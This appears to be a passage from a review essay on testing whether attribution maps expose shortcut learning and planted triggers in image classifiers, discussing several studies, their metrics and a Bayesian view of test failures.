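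All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for the blur directly. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and others had found the same for non-visible cues in 2021. This may be because blurring removes edges, so a method that favours edges has less to highlight in the region that matters.

The results for an unknown tag are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, CCM was between 0.32 and 0.42 on all three tasks, which counts as weak similarity under the paper's rule of thumb. So the defective and normal networks produced different maps even when the image had no tag. The paper still concludes that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue, and it may be right, because the engineer would have to notice something odd without a normal network for comparison. Two normal networks with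 different starting weights might also have quite different maps, so a CCM of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar those would be.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. Influence functions show the training images that most affected an answer.

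| Explanation | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, those who saw any of the explanations gave the defective network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none. The explanations therefore seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected it. TCAV requires the user to name a concept to test, so it can't help someone who hasn't thought of the tag.

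### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the pessimistic conclusion. They constructed three kinds of artificial maps for a network that separates hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the shortcut. The ideal maps marked the stripe whenever they should, the noisy maps added random values, and the random maps contained only random values. Their K-SSD scores were 1.000, 0.970 and 0.965, so maps with no information got a nearly perfect score.

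This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that two random images had an SSIM below 0.00023. The scale of the numbers may explain the difference. SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero. For two maps of independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, it is roughly

$$\frac{c}{2s^2 + c}$$

where $c = 0.0009$ with the usual settings and a pixel range of 1. This gives about 0.01 for $s = 0.2$ but 0.98 for $s = 0.003$. The same noise can therefore look unrelated or almost identical, depending on how a program scales the maps.

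Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require a similarity function. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They then used the maps from 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier to predict, from a single map, whether the network it came from depends on the cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on new images and the remaining 60 networks, so chance is 0.5.

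The idea comes from information theory. If $P_1$ is the distribution of maps from networks that depend on the cue and $P_0$ the distribution from those that don't, an ideal detector's average loss in bits is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_0, P_1)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors were rarely good enough for their loss to give a reliable estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy was 0.82 on the ideal invented maps, 0.70 on the noisy ones and 0.51 on the random ones, which is the order we would want.

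They then tested integrated gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. In the table, "clean images" have no cue and come from classes that the cue wasn't linked to.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
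| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the detector could almost always identify a defective network from a map of an image that had nothing to do with the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the problem in these maps.

This doesn't help the engineer much, because she has only one network and no labels. The detector learned from the labelled maps of 140 networks, half of which depended on the same cue it later had to find. It could also have learned some other difference between the two groups, such as the overall size of the scores, which might not reveal what the shortcut is. A harder test would be to train the detector on tags and stripes and then try it on blur.

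The two papers are therefore compatible. Maps can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice, as the watermark experiment also suggested. So a low attribution share in joined images shows that the usual way of reading a map is misleading, but the map may still contain information about the network.

### A shortcut with no location

An attribution map shows where in an image a network's evidence is, so it is of limited use when the shortcut covers the whole image. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, include such a shortcut in a dataset closely related to the joined MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. They pasted Fashion-MNIST garments of varying size and rotation at random places on CIFAR-10 photographs. The task was to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast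 over the whole image, and it matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

The colour cast also tints the garment. A network that uses only the tint could detect it from the garment's pixels alone, and a faithful map would then put 100% of its score on the garment. A user would probably conclude that the network recognises garments. The map would correctly locate the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the evidence was colour rather than shape.

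The same thing could happen in a joined image. Suppose someone brightens all the dresses slightly. The label still depends on the garment half, so a map that highlights that half passes the test whether the network uses the garment's shape or its brightness. The experimenter can find out which one it uses by randomising the brightness while keeping the garment the same.

Dembinsky and colleagues did something similar by testing each network on two kinds of altered image. One showed only the garment on a plain background, and the other showed only the shortcut. If $A_{\mathrm{FG}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{SC}}$ are the accuracies on these images, the network's foreground preference is

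$$\Phi = A_{\mathrm{FG}} - A_{\mathrm{SC}}$$

In the colour-cast test, the second image was a uniform tint. A network that classifies it correctly must be using colour, but no map could show this by where it highlights. Like blanking, both tests use unfamiliar images, so they are better at measuring what the network can do with one kind of evidence than how it weighs the two kinds together.

### A better map without a better network

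Dembinsky and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training a network to produce better maps would also make it rely less on shortcuts. They compared four additions to ordinary training, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table summarises the ResNet-18 results.

| Name | Addition to ordinary training | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Also classify the garment alone on a plain background | Clearest gains in accuracy, modest gains in attribution share |
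| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when a circle covers the garment | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Penalise gradients outside the garment | Clear gains in attribution share, small gains in accuracy |
| Alignment | Reward gradient maps that match the garment's outline | Clear gains in attribution share, small gains in accuracy |

The two methods that act on the maps raised the garment's attribution share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average for shortcuts that can be separated from the garment. It helped less with the colour cast, because cutting out a tinted garment keeps the tint.

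Attribution share and accuracy measure different things, so comparing 14 points with 1.6 doesn't by itself prove that the maps changed more than the networks. The comparison with Sufficiency is more convincing because it shows that accuracy could have risen more, at least for the square and the backgrounds. The paper reports each method at the strength that gave the highest accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, which favours every method, so the 1.6 points may be an overestimate.

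The toy digit-and-garment problem shows how a map can improve without any change in what the network relies on. With the digit $a$, the garment $b$ and $\mathrm{clip}(a)$ defined as before, compare these two classifiers:

$$S_1 = 2a + b, \qquad S_2 = 4\,\mathrm{clip}(a) + b$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ give the same logit as each other for every combination of digit and garment, and in both the digit decides the answer whenever the halves disagree. But for $S_1$ the gradient is 2 on the digit and 1 on the garment, so the garment gets 33% of the score. For $S_2$ the gradient on the digit is 0, because the function is flat around $a = \pm 1$, so the garment gets 100%. A penalty on gradients outside the garment could turn $S_1$ into $S_2$ without changing how much the network relies on the digit.

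Occlusion correctly gives the garment 33% in both cases, because replacing the digit with 0 changes the logit by 2 and replacing the garment changes it by 1. This agrees with the finding that occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less, and less consistently, than the gradient methods. The toy example doesn't explain the result for integrated gradients, though. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients also gives the garment 33% for both classifiers, yet in the experiment it improved in much the same way as the plain gradient.

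Even when the network does change, the map can change more. In one ResNet-18 experiment, Dembinsky and colleagues used all four additions together on training images in which the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy with random squares rose, foreground preference rose, and the maps moved towards the garment. But a fidelity score, computed by removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels in turn, fell for all the attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues think the network was still sensitive to things that the improved maps no longer showed.

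These results come from networks trained to produce particular attribution maps, and most networks aren't trained that way. But they show that an auditor shouldn't accept a map that highlights the right part of the image as evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut, especially if the developer used maps during training. Randomising the shortcut directly tests whether the network still uses it.

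### Larger images and planted triggers

A shortcut could be in many more places in an ordinary photograph than in a joined image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on ImageNet photographs with a planted trigger, a small picture that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Each trigger measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the 224 by 224 photograph, and could appear anywhere in it. Each of the four triggers, which included a smiley face and a strawberry, produced the intended wrong answer in at least 92% of tests.

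Casper and colleagues used 16 methods to compute maps for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 on 100 photographs with triggers. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and a few others beat it modestly on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently.

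The scoring may have helped occlusion, because covering patches of the image tends to produce solid blobs and the target was a solid square. As with cosine similarity, a map that marks only a quarter of the target scores about 0.5, even if that quarter is the only part of the target the network uses. Measuring the share of attribution that falls inside the target would have been fairer to the methods that score single pixels.

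The methods also had the advantage that every test image contained the trigger, which a real user's data may not. Casper and colleagues point out that such methods can only describe how a network responds to features in the data the user already has. If none of the engineer's radiographs had the hospital tag, even a faithful method could not highlight it. A joined-image test doesn't measure this limitation, because every image contains both halves.

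### When failure counts for more than success

The best argument for simple tests is that a method that can't find the half of a joined image that the classifier uses probably won't find a small tag in a radiograph. Failing such a test can therefore be strong evidence against a method, even if passing it is only weak evidence that the method will expose real shortcuts.

An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose we give a method a 50% chance of being sound, meaning that its maps would also be reliable on photographs. The table shows how a test result should change that probability.

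| Test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Chance the method is sound after a pass | Chance it is sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Easy test with a flaw | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

In the first row, a pass raises our confidence in a method only slightly because many unsound methods also pass, while a failure lowers it a lot. In the second row, some peculiarity of the toy images makes sound methods fail too, so a failure means little. How much a failure should lower our confidence therefore depends on how often sound methods fail, which an experimenter can reduce by checking the network, the score and the settings.

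The network must depend on one half of the image, and the score must allow for a network that uses only part of that half. If a method fails when scored by intersection over union but passes when scored by attribution share, the failure probably comes from the score.

Results that depend on a method's settings are harder to judge. A black baseline hides most of a digit image, but few photographs have such large areas of pure black. If integrated gradients fails with a black baseline and passes with another one, as it did in *AttributionLab*, the failure is evidence against that baseline and not against every use of the method. The failure still matters to people who use the default baseline, because they can't check which baseline is right for a real photograph.

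Small images cause a similar problem for Grad-CAM. An unmodified ResNet-18 shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32, so a joined image of 56 by 28 pixels becomes a grid of two cells by one, compared with seven by seven for a standard photograph. Each cell can also respond to almost anything in the picture, so a high score in the bottom cell may not come from the garment. If Grad-CAM fails on these small images, the experimenter should enlarge them, retrain the network and test Grad-CAM again before drawing conclusions about photographs.

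Other failures are more likely to carry over to photographs. Gradient maps leak on BlockMNIST, seemingly because the digit's position varies, and the position of objects in photographs varies too. Maps also tended to follow brightness in tests with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs.

Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how strongly a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool, partly because they used only 12 triggers. But they also say planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than real faults. If so, a failure that isn't due to the scoring should count for more, because the method has missed a cue that nearly always determined the answer.
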